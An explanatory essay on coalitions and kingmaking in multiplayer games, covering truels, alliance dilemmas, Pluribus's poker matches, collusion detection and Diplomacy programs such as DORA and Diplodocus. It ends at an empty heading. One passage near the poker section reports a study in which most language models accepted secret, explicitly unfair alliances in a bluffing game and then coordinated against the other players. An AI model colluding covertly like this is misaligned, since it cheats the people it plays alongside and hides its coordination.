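Players may fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study three-way duels between perfect shots. Each player most wants to survive, then wants as few opponents as possible to survive, and then prefers one opponent to the other. When shots are simultaneous and there is more than one round, nobody survives in equilibrium. All three players would rather everyone survived than nobody, but holding fire is not safe unless they can enforce an agreement.

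Forming an alliance can itself be a social dilemma. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied three-player games in which each player has two moves. They fixed one player's behavior and examined the resulting game between the other two. If that game was a social dilemma, they called it an alliance dilemma.

A social dilemma is a situation in which two players do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Call each player's payoff *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the other gets *S*. Hughes and colleagues use these conditions:

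- *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*, so cooperating together is better than defecting together or being let down.
- *T* > *R*, so a player can gain by betraying a partner (greed), or *P* > *S*, so defecting protects a player from being let down (fear). At least one of these must hold.
- The dilemma is strict if 2*R* > *T* + *S* as well, so that the pair earn more by both cooperating than when one betrays the other.

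Two of their games are the majority game, which they call Matching, and the minority game, which they call Odd One Out. The only change is that the winners share a prize of 1, which all three players split if they choose the same number. Suppose Carol always plays 0, and Alice and Bob can ally against her.

| Payoff to Alice | Both cooperate (*R*) | Both defect (*P*) | Only Alice defects (*T*) | Only Bob defects (*S*) |
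|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Matching, Alice and Bob cooperate by both playing 1, which leaves Carol with nothing. Alice can't gain by betraying Bob, but she gets nothing if she plays 1 and he doesn't. If Bob plays 1 with probability *c*, Alice averages *c*/2 by playing 1 and *c*/2 + (1 − *c*)/3 by playing 0, as Carol does. Alice therefore does better by playing 0 unless she is certain that Bob will play 1. This makes Matching a strict dilemma, caused by the fear that a partner won't cooperate.

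In Odd One Out, Alice and Bob cooperate by copying Carol, so that all three split the prize. If Bob copies her with probability *m*, Alice averages *m*/3 if she also copies Carol and *m* if she plays 1, so she has a reason to betray him. But if Alice and Bob both play 1, Carol is the odd one out and takes everything. This dilemma comes from greed. It is not strict, because Alice and Bob would do better by taking turns as the odd one out than by both copying Carol.

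Hughes and colleagues then had two programs learn by gradually shifting towards moves that won more, while the third player kept repeating one move. In Matching, the learners ended up copying the third player and got 1/3 of the prize each, unless they started exactly at the cooperative solution. In Odd One Out, they tended to stop copying the third player altogether, and it won the whole prize.

To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games and tried 11 fixed strategies for the third player in each. They counted a game if any of these strategies created a dilemma for the other two players. Of the games, 54% contained an alliance dilemma, and 12% of those, or about 6% of all the games, contained a strict one. The 54% figure doesn't measure how often a dilemma would arise in play. Dilemmas were more common when the third player's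 behaviour was more predictable.

### Contracts between programs

Hughes and colleagues also tested a longer game, Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to an opponent or throws it away. After 15 turns, whoever holds the most chips wins, and tied players share the prize.

If everyone throws their chips away, the result is a three-way draw and each player gets 1/3. Two players who swap chips can share the prize and get 1/2 each. But once Alice has received a chip from Bob, she can keep it and throw away the chip she promised him.

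Through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), all three programs learned to throw away their chips. When the researchers replaced one program with a simple bot that copied a particular opponent's actions, that opponent learned to give chips to the bot, and the two shared the prize. The three learners had not developed this habit of returning favours by themselves.

The researchers then let the programs make contracts. On each turn, every player could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of their own. If two players proposed the same deal, the game forced both to carry it out. Two programs that could make contracts learned to swap chips and consistently shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could make contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair.

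In a looser version, a program that signed a contract had six turns to keep its promise and was penalized if it didn't. Without intervention, programs in this version tend to learn never to sign, because early in training they break their promises by accident and are penalized. To prevent this, the researchers made the programs propose contracts some of the time during training. The programs then learned to form alliances, but gave away fewer chips than under the binding contracts.

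Hughes and colleagues tested contracts only in Gifting, not in Matching or Odd One Out. Their programs were small neural networks that learned from scratch and could not talk to each other. In 2020, the researchers called learning to form lasting, adaptable alliances without human data an open problem. In 2022, Cicero did make alliances with people in Diplomacy, but it had learned from records of human games, so it does not settle whether programs would discover alliances by themselves.

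### What a kingmaker can take from a better player

Players need a reason to join a coalition, but a kingmaker can decide the game without one. A kingmaker will lose whatever they do, so game theory cannot predict from the prize alone whom they will help. A stronger player can't guarantee a win if the result depends on that choice.

Bossert and colleagues give an example with three players who never miss and fire once each, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol. Suppose Bob and Carol both dislike Alice more than they dislike each other. If Alice holds fire, Bob will too, because he knows Carol will then shoot Alice. If Alice shoots Bob, Carol shoots her, and if she shoots Carol, Bob shoots her. Alice dies in every case, so she kills whichever of the two she dislikes more and leaves the other as the only survivor.

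All three players shoot equally well, so their likes and dislikes decide the result. With more than one round, the sole survivor is the player whom neither opponent dislikes most, if there is one. If instead Alice dislikes Bob most, Bob dislikes Carol most and Carol dislikes Alice most, Carol survives when the number of rounds is even and Alice when it is odd. Kilgour and Brams, in *Backward Induction is not Robust*, use truels to show that the result can also depend on whether the players know when the game will end.

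How much kingmaking lowers a better player's win rate depends on how often it happens and whom the kingmakers favour. Suppose Alice beats Bob in 80% of the games they decide between themselves, and Carol decides which of them wins the rest. If Carol decides a quarter of all games and picks the winner by flipping a coin, Alice wins 72.5% overall. If Carol always picks Bob, Alice wins 60%. If Carol decides half of all games and always picks Bob, Alice wins 40%.

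Kingmakers who choose at random therefore reduce Alice's lead but can't make her the underdog. To make her the underdog, they have to favour Bob consistently. They might do this because they resent the better player, or because they expect to face her again and want to discourage her from attacking them. But they might instead favour Alice, for instance in return for a better finishing position.

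A player with nothing left to win can also make a credible threat. If Carol tells Alice that she will hand the game to Bob unless Alice stops attacking her, Carol loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Alice may have to leave Carol territory or money that Alice could have taken, and Bob can make Carol an offer too. Skill at shooting or planning moves does not help Alice much here, but skill at bargaining might.

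## Poker: Pluribus won at a table where nobody could combine against it

In 2019, Pluribus made money against professionals at six-player tables. Equilibrium play guarantees little at such a table, as the Lemonade Stand game shows, so Brown and Sandholm aimed to build a program that would beat strong humans in practice. The matches are good evidence that Pluribus was the better player, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against opponents who worked together, because the rules forbade that and the pay gave the professionals as a group no reason to try it.

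### How Pluribus chose its bets

Pluribus first worked out a strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, by playing against itself. It began with random moves and improved through counterfactual regret minimization. After each practice hand, it went back over one player's decisions and calculated what the other options would have earned. It kept a running score for each option, called the regret.

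Suppose the program folds, calls and raises equally often in some situation. Folding loses $100 on average, calling wins $100 and raising wins $150, so the program averages $50. Folding did $150 worse than this average, so its regret falls by 150. The regret for calling rises by 50 and the regret for raising by 100. The program then chooses among the options with positive regret, in proportion to that regret. If this was its first visit to the situation, it will call a third of the time and raise two-thirds of the time on the next visit.

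The average strategy from this process approaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but it may not with six players. The method still guarantees that, over enough practice games against copies of itself, the program does as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. That guarantee doesn't carry over to a table of humans.

No-limit hold'em has too many situations for a program to treat each one separately, so Pluribus considered between one and 14 bet sizes at a time. Its blueprint strategy sorted the possible cards into 200 groups in each round after the first. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

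During a match, Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first round of betting. From the second round on, it searched for a better strategy for the hand it was in. When three or more players were left in the second round, searching to the end of the hand would have taken too long, so Pluribus stopped the search early and had to estimate how the rest of the hand would go.

Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why that estimate is difficult. Suppose one player chooses secretly, and then the other chooses. If the first player's search assumes that the second will pick at random, every option looks equally good, and the search may settle on always playing rock. A real opponent could then always play paper.

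Pluribus avoided this by letting every player still in the hand choose to continue with the blueprint or one of three modified versions of it. Each version multiplied the probability of a different action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. An unbalanced strategy does badly in this search because an opponent can switch to the version that exploits it. But the players in the search choose separately, each for their own profit, so the search does not cover what two opponents could do with a joint plan.

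Pluribus also had to estimate its opponents' cards. It began each hand by treating all 1,326 possible pairs as equally likely. At the end of each betting round, it updated the odds of each pair as if each opponent had played the way Pluribus would have with those cards. Brown and Sandholm call this "unsafe search" because it can go badly wrong even against one opponent. They used it because it tends to win more in practice than the safer methods and runs about four times as fast.

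Colluders could probably exploit that estimate. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) point out in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* that a colluding player might raise after every raise by a partner, whatever cards they hold. Pluribus would treat the two raises as signs of two strong hands and would often fold. It would repeat the mistake, because it played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents' habits.

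### Five professionals and one Pluribus

Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, took part in the main experiment. Five of them played against one copy of Pluribus on each of 12 days, for 10,000 hands in total.

Luck has a large effect on poker results even over 10,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm reduced this effect with AIVAT, a statistical method that estimates how much of a result came from the cards and the program's own random choices, then subtracts that part. The method does not favour either side on average, and it cuts the variance by a factor of about nine and the standard error by a factor of about three.

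After this correction, Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, or about $4.80 a hand, with a standard error of 25 mbb/game. A program that only broke even would do at least this well about 2.8% of the time (p = 0.028, in a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning). The two-sided 95% confidence interval is about −1 to 97 mbb/game, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

Facebook AI (2019), where Brown worked, reported a p-value of 0.021 for the same experiment. The difference from the paper's p-value may come from 13 extra hands that the professionals played but the paper leaves out. Including them raises the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9, which gives a p-value of 0.021 if the standard error stays the same.

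AIVAT requires knowing how a player would have acted with other cards, so Brown and Sandholm could not apply it fully to the humans. They list the professionals' results after subtracting only the expected value of the private cards in each hand. Six of the thirteen finished ahead and seven behind, but the margins of error are too large to rank them.

Combined and weighted by number of hands, these thirteen results put the professionals about 73 mbb/game ahead of Pluribus. This is compatible with the AIVAT result, because without AIVAT the standard error would be up to about 75. But the evidence that Pluribus won this experiment depends on AIVAT's correction for luck.

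### One professional and five copies

In the other experiment, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands this way, and on average they lost 32 mbb/game (standard error 15, p = 0.014). To further reduce the effect of luck, the researchers replayed every hand with Pluribus in the human's seat and compared the results.

A third professional, Linus Loeliger, played 5,000 hands after Brown and Sandholm had submitted their paper. Facebook AI says many people consider him the best player in the world at six-player no-limit cash games.

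| Professional | Loss per hand (mbb/game) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | 25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5 | 10 |

The three together lost 23 mbb/game. Loeliger's loss is too small to distinguish from breaking even, and Ferguson's alone is not statistically significant either.

This setup suits the lone player better than most. All five opponents used the same fixed strategy, and Ge and colleagues found that a player can secure an equal share under those conditions. Loeliger came close to an equal share. The copies also could not collude on purpose, because they did not know who their opponents were and did not adjust to them.

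### What discouraged a coalition

The professionals knew which seat was Pluribus's. They played under fixed aliases, so they could study each other's habits without knowing each other's identities. According to Brown and Sandholm, the researchers asked them not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running, try to identify the other participants, or intentionally collude with any player. Each professional could still look for weaknesses in Pluribus on their own, and Facebook AI stresses that they had thousands of hands to do so.

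The pay also gave the professionals little reason to cooperate. They divided $50,000 according to their results, with each earning this amount per hand:

pay in dollars = 1 + 0.005 × *X*

Here *X* is the player's win rate in mbb/game after the simpler luck correction, limited to between −120 and 120. A player who broke even earned $1 a hand, and the limits kept pay between $0.40 and $1.60.

Brown and Sandholm designed this formula to match the incentives of an ordinary cash game, but the total payout was fixed at $50,000. The professionals would have had no more to share even if they had all cooperated and taken much more money from Pluribus. Two of them could have earned more by colluding, but only at the expense of the other professionals.

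Facebook AI acknowledges that poker offers "limited opportunity for players to communicate and collude" and that the same approach may not succeed in every multiplayer setting.

### Cash games and tournaments

Players in a cash game, which has no fixed prize pool, have little reason to attack whoever is winning. A dollar is worth the same whether it comes from the best player or the worst, and it is easier to win from the worst. The best player's earlier winnings do not threaten anyone else, because nobody is competing for first place. Players therefore tend to do better by avoiding the strongest opponent and looking for weaker ones.

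In a tournament, players keep their chips from hand to hand, drop out when they have none left, and win prizes according to how long they last. This gives players a reason to combine against anyone who is all-in (has bet all their chips).

The Independent Chip Model is the common way to value tournament chips. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on a poker-playing language model, mentions it as the usual model when payoffs aren't proportional to chips. The model assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of all the chips, then works out each lower place the same way among the players not yet assigned a higher one.

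Suppose three players are left and the prizes are $70 for first place and $30 for second. Alice and Bob have 4,500 chips each and Carol has 1,000. Carol goes all-in, and Alice and Bob both call. This example ignores the blinds.

| Result of the hand | Alice's chips | Bob's chips | Carol's chips | Alice's expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hand | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1,000 | $44.05 |
| Alice wins | 6,500 | 3,500 | 0 | $56.00 |
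| Bob wins | 3,500 | 6,500 | 0 | $44.00 |
| Carol wins | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 | $34.65 |

If Alice doesn't win the hand, she loses 1,000 chips. If Bob wins, this costs her only about five cents of expected prize money, because Carol is out and Alice is sure of at least second place. If Carol wins, it costs her $9.40. In a cash game, Alice would lose the same amount whether Bob or Carol won.

Alice therefore wants Bob to stay in the hand. Carol has nothing left to bet and cannot be bluffed into folding, so a bluff by Alice could only push out Bob. If Alice's cards are too weak to beat Carol's, she would be removing the only player who might beat her. Alice and Bob will often both call and then stop betting, which is known as checking the hand down. If all three hands are equally likely to be best, this eliminates Carol two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if only Alice or Bob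 plays on.

Alice and Bob can do this without an agreement, but they don't always want to. If Alice's cards are as good as the others', driving Bob out gives her an even chance against Carol and an expected prize of $45.33, compared with $44.88 for checking down. The reason to cooperate also depends on how the prize money is split. If the winner took it all, Alice's expected prize would be proportional to her chips, and she would not care which opponent took them.

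This kind of coalition usually works against the player in the weakest position. Players go all-in most often when they are short of chips, and the others gain by eliminating them. A player with a large stack is harder to attack because only a player with at least as many chips can eliminate them in a single hand.

### What collusion is worth, and how to detect it

Researchers can calculate what a perfect pair would take from a perfect opponent only in tiny versions of poker. Mazrooei and colleagues instead measured what programs could gain in a larger game, a three-player version of limit hold'em with two betting rounds. They trained pairs of programs with the same regret method, but each program counted 90% of its partner's winnings as its own. On average, the pairs gained 53 mbb a hand over a normal strategy, about as much as Pluribus won against the professionals.

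They then created seven types of player, each in a strong version and a weak version that sorted cards more crudely. Every possible group of three played a million hands. The table shows the average winnings of five of the types across all their opponents, in mbb per hand.

| Type of player | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| The two colluders | 36.6 and 36.1 | −11.5 and −11.9 |
| Never colludes | 32.1 | −14.8 |
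| Defends itself when colluders are at the table | 32.4 | −14.7 |
| Always defends itself | 20.1 | −16.9 |

The colluders did only three or four mbb a hand better than the normal players because they rarely met their partners. Each played in 78 groups, and its partner was in 12 of them. If all the extra winnings came from those 12 groups, each strong colluder gained roughly 28 mbb a hand when playing with its partner.

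The weak colluders still lost money overall, so their collusion made up for only a small part of their lack of skill. These results are averages over all opponents, so they don't show whether the weak pair could beat a strong player sitting alone with them.

The strong player who defended against a coalition at every table won about 12 mbb a hand less than the normal player. A program like Pluribus, which does not adapt, would have to accept lower winnings against honest opponents to protect itself from dishonest ones.

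To detect collusion, Mazrooei and colleagues estimated how much each action changed every player's expected winnings. In one of their examples, a player's actions lower their own expected winnings by 3 and raise their partner's by 8, while the partner's actions lower the partner's own by 6 and raise the first player's by 13. The pair's score is the sum of these four changes, 12. Pairs who help each other at a third player's expense get high scores.

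The strong colluders scored highest of the 91 pairs, at 101, and the weak colluders came second, at 39. Two players who weren't working together, but whose flawed strategies happened to help whoever sat in a particular seat, scored 38. A different scoring formula put this non-colluding pair first. The researchers therefore suggest using the scores to decide which players a human should investigate. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) instead measures how much one player's actions reveal about another's, and also applies this method to poker.

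Mazrooei and colleagues used programs because they knew of no suitable set of human games with identified colluders. Their figures show that collusion can be profitable at poker, but not how common it is or how much human colluders earn.

### Poker programs and language models in 2025 and 2026

Much of a six-player poker match is played between two players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on the bluffing game Liar's Poker, notes that most players fold in the first round of a hold'em hand, which often leaves only two. It is therefore unclear how well programs like Pluribus would do if everyone stayed in for every round. Early folds would also give a coalition fewer chances to act together in the later rounds, when the largest bets usually come.

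Poker programs still have weaker guarantees with many players than with two. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that no one has solved a multiplayer game comparable to two-player limit hold'em. The paper studies the kind of search Pluribus performs during play, which can make a strategy worse. With two players, the safer search methods ensure that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint. With three or more, a change in one player's strategy can move money between the others in ways the two-player methods don't account for.

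Li and Huang measure the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. Search without a safety check increased this amount noticeably in 80% of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% in three-player Leduc poker. Their check catches every such case, and the program then goes back to the blueprint. The check also rejects some harmless improvements. Because it considers only one player changing at a time, it does not protect against two players who change their strategies together.

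Most tests of language models at poker use two players, so they can't measure coalitions. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) tests models against a commercial program that approximates equilibrium play. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb a hand to this program with a standard prompt, and 57 with detailed guidance from expert players for each situation. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204 with the standard prompt and 80 with the guidance. Some of the errors are very basic. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but wrote that it held a king and a queen and had no pair.

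*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tests language models at six-player hold'em and against Slumbot, a strong two-player program. Each model played only 100 hands against Slumbot, so those results mostly reflect luck. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, did best, winning about 2.8 big blinds a hand, nearly 60 times Pluribus's win rate, while GPT-5 roughly broke even.

Language models may be more willing to collude than able to play well. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested twelve models in Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game in which players lay cards face down and the next player can challenge them. They offered each model a secret alliance with one other player, through either a private message channel or shared hints, and told it the alliance was unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least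 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused these offers, but often accepted when unfairness was not mentioned.

An alliance also needed a willing partner. GPT-4.1 always accepted the shared hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time and Claude refused, so only 3% of its offers led to an alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play full games. The allies coordinated against the other players and outscored them, but the researchers ran each setup only three times and had supplied the means to collude.

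## Diplomacy without messages: a strong player depends on what the others expect

In no-press Diplomacy, players can combine against anyone, but they must do so without talking. Strong players need partners too, so part of their skill is making moves that others understand. DORA, a program that learned entirely by playing copies of itself, beat some of the best people at two-player Diplomacy but did no better than average with people in the seven-player game. Diplodocus, which stayed close to the way people play, came first in a tournament against human players.

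### Allies who cannot talk

Players can also signal in ways other than supporting a neighbour's unit. Paquette and colleagues explain that a player can propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. On sites that accept impossible orders, a Russian army in St Petersburg might "support" a move from Paris to London, which it cannot reach, to suggest that France attack England.

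A player can also signal that they want peace by giving up a possible gain, for example by leaving a neighbour's weakly defended centre alone or moving units away from a shared border. The neighbour has to notice this and interpret it correctly, since the same orders could mean that the player is busy elsewhere.

Paquette and colleagues counted how often people supported another player's unit. Such orders made up 14.7% of all support orders in no-press games, about the same as the 14.4% in games with private messages. But only 7.7% of them decided whether an attack or defence succeeded in no-press games, compared with 23.6% when players could talk. Some of the supports that didn't affect the outcome may still have worked as signals.

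Holding a leader back can take less coordination than attacking one, because the defenders can use a stalemate line, a chain of provinces that the leader cannot break through. Suppose a province on the line has three neighbours that the leader controls. Even if the leader has 17 units, an attack there can have a strength of three at most, with one unit moving and two supporting. If two units that the leader cannot reach support the defender, the defence also has a strength of three. An attack has to be stronger than the defence to succeed, so this one fails every time.

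Once the line is complete, the partners can give the same orders every turn, so they don't need to talk. But they have to complete it in time, and each of them has to keep giving the right orders. Support for a unit that is holding its ground has no effect if that unit tries to move, so a partner who moves at the wrong moment can open a gap. A partner can also open one on purpose, as any of the five players who held the line against France could have.

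### Programs that learned from human games

In the one-against-six test, researchers usually give each program a turn as the outsider. An equal share for each of the seven players is 14.3%. The six copies have the same habits, which helps them in a game where allies have to guess what each other will do.

DipNet, the program that Paquette and colleagues built in 2019, learned to predict people's orders from the current board and the previous turn's orders, which the researchers found were enough to tell who was friendly with whom. It correctly predicted 61% of the orders for single units, and a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time.

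The strongest earlier program was Albert, which uses hand-written rules and forms alliances without messages. A lone DipNet won 28.9% of its games outright against six Alberts. A lone Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets, which eliminated it in 81% of games. Equally good players would each win less than 14.3% of games outright, because some games end in a draw.

Paquette and colleagues then trained a copy of DipNet further through self-play. In games among copies of itself, this version supported other players' units more often than the original (9.1% of support orders versus 7.4%), but its support made a difference about half as often (5.3% versus 10.2%). It had become worse at coordinating, although the two versions had similar overall ratings.

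SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built in 2020, combines imitation with search. On each turn, an imitation model suggests likely sets of orders for all seven players. SearchBot tries combinations of them, assuming that everyone will play like the imitation model from the next turn on. It then uses a regret method, as Pluribus did, to look for an equilibrium for the current turn. Search raised the score against six DipNets from about 20% for the imitation model alone to 49.4% for SearchBot. A single DipNet against six SearchBots scored 0.8%.

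SearchBot also played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6%, nearly twice an equal share, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57, and ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players.

### DORA, which learned without human games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* describes two versions of DORA that both started from random play. On each turn of a practice game, the program listed promising sets of orders for each player, estimated an equilibrium among them, and learned to predict the equilibrium orders and how well each player would do. It also looked for better orders by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in a good set.

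The two-player version of DORA faced five people who ranked between 1st and 29th on webDiplomacy at the France-against-Austria game and could practise against it as much as they liked. In 26 games, DORA won all 13 as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. It averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA's play was superhuman, but it still had weaknesses. A program that the researchers trained purely to beat it won 90.5% of the time.

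The seven-player version had a smaller network, and to save computing time the researchers left out the search for new orders during part of its training. The table shows how it and other programs scored in the one-against-six test. HumanDNVI-NPU was trained much like DORA, but it started from human games and kept taking its candidate orders from a model of human play during training.

| Programs A and B | A alone among six Bs | B alone among six As |
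|---|---|---|
| SearchBot and DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA and DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA and a second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

One DORA playing against six DipNets scored more than an equal share, and against six SearchBots it scored slightly less. But one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored almost nothing.

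### Lack of skill or unfamiliar habits?

DORA may have struggled because it was weaker, or because it had learned habits that the other programs did not share. If skill alone decided these games, the better program in each pair would score above 14.3% as the outsider and the worse one below. The first three pairs in the table fit that pattern. In the last three, both programs score below 14.3%, so skill alone does not explain those results.

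Shared habits can produce this result. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a unit next to a province that Carol defends with one unit. They take the province if one attacks and the other supports the attack. If both attack, each attack has a strength of one and fails. If both give support, nobody attacks. In a group where the player further west always attacks, partners succeed without talking. A newcomer used to the opposite rule fails with every partner, even though that rule would work just as well in a group that shared it.

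The six players therefore gain from each other while the newcomer falls behind. They act much like a coalition against the newcomer, although none of them is trying to weaken that player.

The two DORAs are the best evidence for this explanation. They learned by the same method from different random starting points, so they should be about equally skilled, yet each did badly among copies of the other. HumanDNVI-NPU also got worse at playing with human-trained programs as its self-play went on. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. Continuing to suggest human orders during training slowed this drift.

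Lack of skill probably explains part of DORA's result too. An earlier program, trained from scratch without the search for new orders, scored 3.5% among six SearchBots. After further training with the search, it scored 8.0%. Skill can also make up for unfamiliar habits, since DORA scored more than an equal share among DipNets, which had learned entirely from people.

### How Diplodocus stays close to human play

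Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built Diplodocus by adding a pull towards human moves to DORA's method. A model that imitates people estimates how likely a person would be to choose each set of orders. Diplodocus subtracts a penalty from its expected score as its play moves away from those probabilities. Once the search has settled, this gives

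chance of choosing a set of orders ∝ *h* × exp(*v* ÷ *λ*)

Here *h* is the chance that a person would choose those orders, *v* is the program's expected score for them, and *λ* is the strength of the pull. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose people choose a familiar set of orders 90% of the time and an unusual set 10% of the time. The program calculates an expected score of 20% for the familiar orders and 25% for the unusual ones.

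| Strength of the pull (*λ*) | Familiar orders | Unusual orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% |

With a strong pull, the program mostly does what people do and shifts only slightly towards higher-scoring orders. With a weak pull, it almost always chooses the higher-scoring orders. If people would choose the unusual orders only once in a million games, a pull of 0.1 would keep them very rare, so self-play could not easily make them common.

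When Diplodocus predicts what the players will do, it models each of them as having a pull toward human play between 0.0001 and 0.1. It then chooses its own orders with the weakest pull, 0.0001. The other players don't know how Diplodocus plays, so it models them as treating it like an ordinary player. On the first turn, it uses a stronger pull so that its openings are varied and look more like human ones.

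Bakhtin and colleagues also tested BRBot, a program trained to find the best reply to the imitation model. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of programs, BRBot scored 18%, DORA 13%, and the two versions of Diplodocus 28% and 29%. They think BRBot learned to rely on mistakes that the imitation model makes and people don't.

Those mistakes matter most in positions that need accurate play, such as stalemate lines. If the partners have a 90% chance of holding a line correctly on each turn, it has only a 35% chance of lasting ten turns. If they have a 99% chance on each turn, it has a 90% chance of lasting that long. A program that expects too many mistakes will therefore underestimate how well a coalition can hold.

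### A tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament in which each game had one program and six people. The 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High, BRBot and DORA played 50 games each. Diplodocus-High had trained with a stronger pull toward human-like play than Diplodocus-Low.

Players had five minutes a turn, and each game ended at a random point. The chance that a game would stop was 20% in each game year from 1909 to 1912, and 40% in each year from 1913. Players knew these odds but not which turn would be last, so they couldn't plan a betrayal for it. The company running the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

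The table shows some of the 43 players who played at least five games. The ranking uses Elo, a rating that also adjusts for the strength of the opponents and for which power each player had.

| Rank | Player | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Best-ranked human | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| 5 | Human with the most games | 22% | 3 | 57 |
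| 6 | BRBot | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | 13% | 3 | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored nearly twice an equal share. DORA scored 13%, close to an equal share. Two people averaged higher than either version of Diplodocus, but one had played only two games and the other only one. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or to distinguish it clearly from BRBot using this tournament alone.

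Three expert players also reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Each expert saw seven games by each program. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with. Two of them thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest, but the third called it very weak. The experts had seen different games, so some of the disagreement may come from the small samples.

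The experts' comments on DORA support both explanations for its poor results. One expert thought it misjudged what people were likely to do, and described a game in which it played Turkey and kept expecting Russia not to attack. This could be a habit that worked in games among copies of DORA. But another expert saw it make easily avoidable blunders even when it was playing alone, which suggests a lack of skill.

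### Did people combine against the programs?

The players knew that every game had one program in it, but not which player it was. Bakhtin and colleagues kept everyone anonymous partly because they worried that people would join forces to eliminate the program. Six strangers who can't talk have trouble agreeing on a target, but if they had known which player was the program, "attack the program" would have been an easy rule to follow. The researchers also paid people by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion.

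The tournament therefore shows how Diplodocus performs when its opponents can't single it out as a program. People could still combine against any player who was ahead, but the average scores don't show how often they did. The experts' comments describe only individual games. In one, Diplodocus-High reached 18 centres as Austria despite pressure on several fronts. In another, it was attacked as France and seemed to accept this and fight on, with little effort to find allies. The expert who reviewed that game thought this style would fail once players could talk.

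Diplodocus may also have avoided some coalitions by looking harmless. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped to develop Cicero. Germany is traditionally an army power, but when playing Germany, Diplodocus often built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a German navy was no threat. Zijlstra found the plan extremely effective, though it depended on France staying away.

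In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus had used signals that he recognised, which DORA often failed to do.

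Zijlstra also noticed that Diplodocus often gave up areas that people would defend and moved into areas that were easier to hold. In one game as England, it abandoned its whole homeland, so it could not build new units. It later recaptured its home centres and finished in a very strong position. Moving this way could make a player harder for a coalition to eliminate, because its units end up where the others cannot easily reach them.

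Zijlstra adopted some of this. When under attack, he now pushes for safe areas, mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, before protecting his home centres. He says this helped him match the program's results for a long time in one tournament. But he still avoids its full German opening, because it commits him to an alliance before he knows whether France is friendly. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the program accepts more risk because it maximises its average score, while experienced human players look for consistent results.

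These are one expert's memories of games he found striking, so they don't show how often such plans succeeded. They do suggest how a strong player can do well without being able to beat everyone at once. Diplodocus chose plans that relied on particular opponents not attacking, and those opponents often didn't attack.

### DipLLM and later progress

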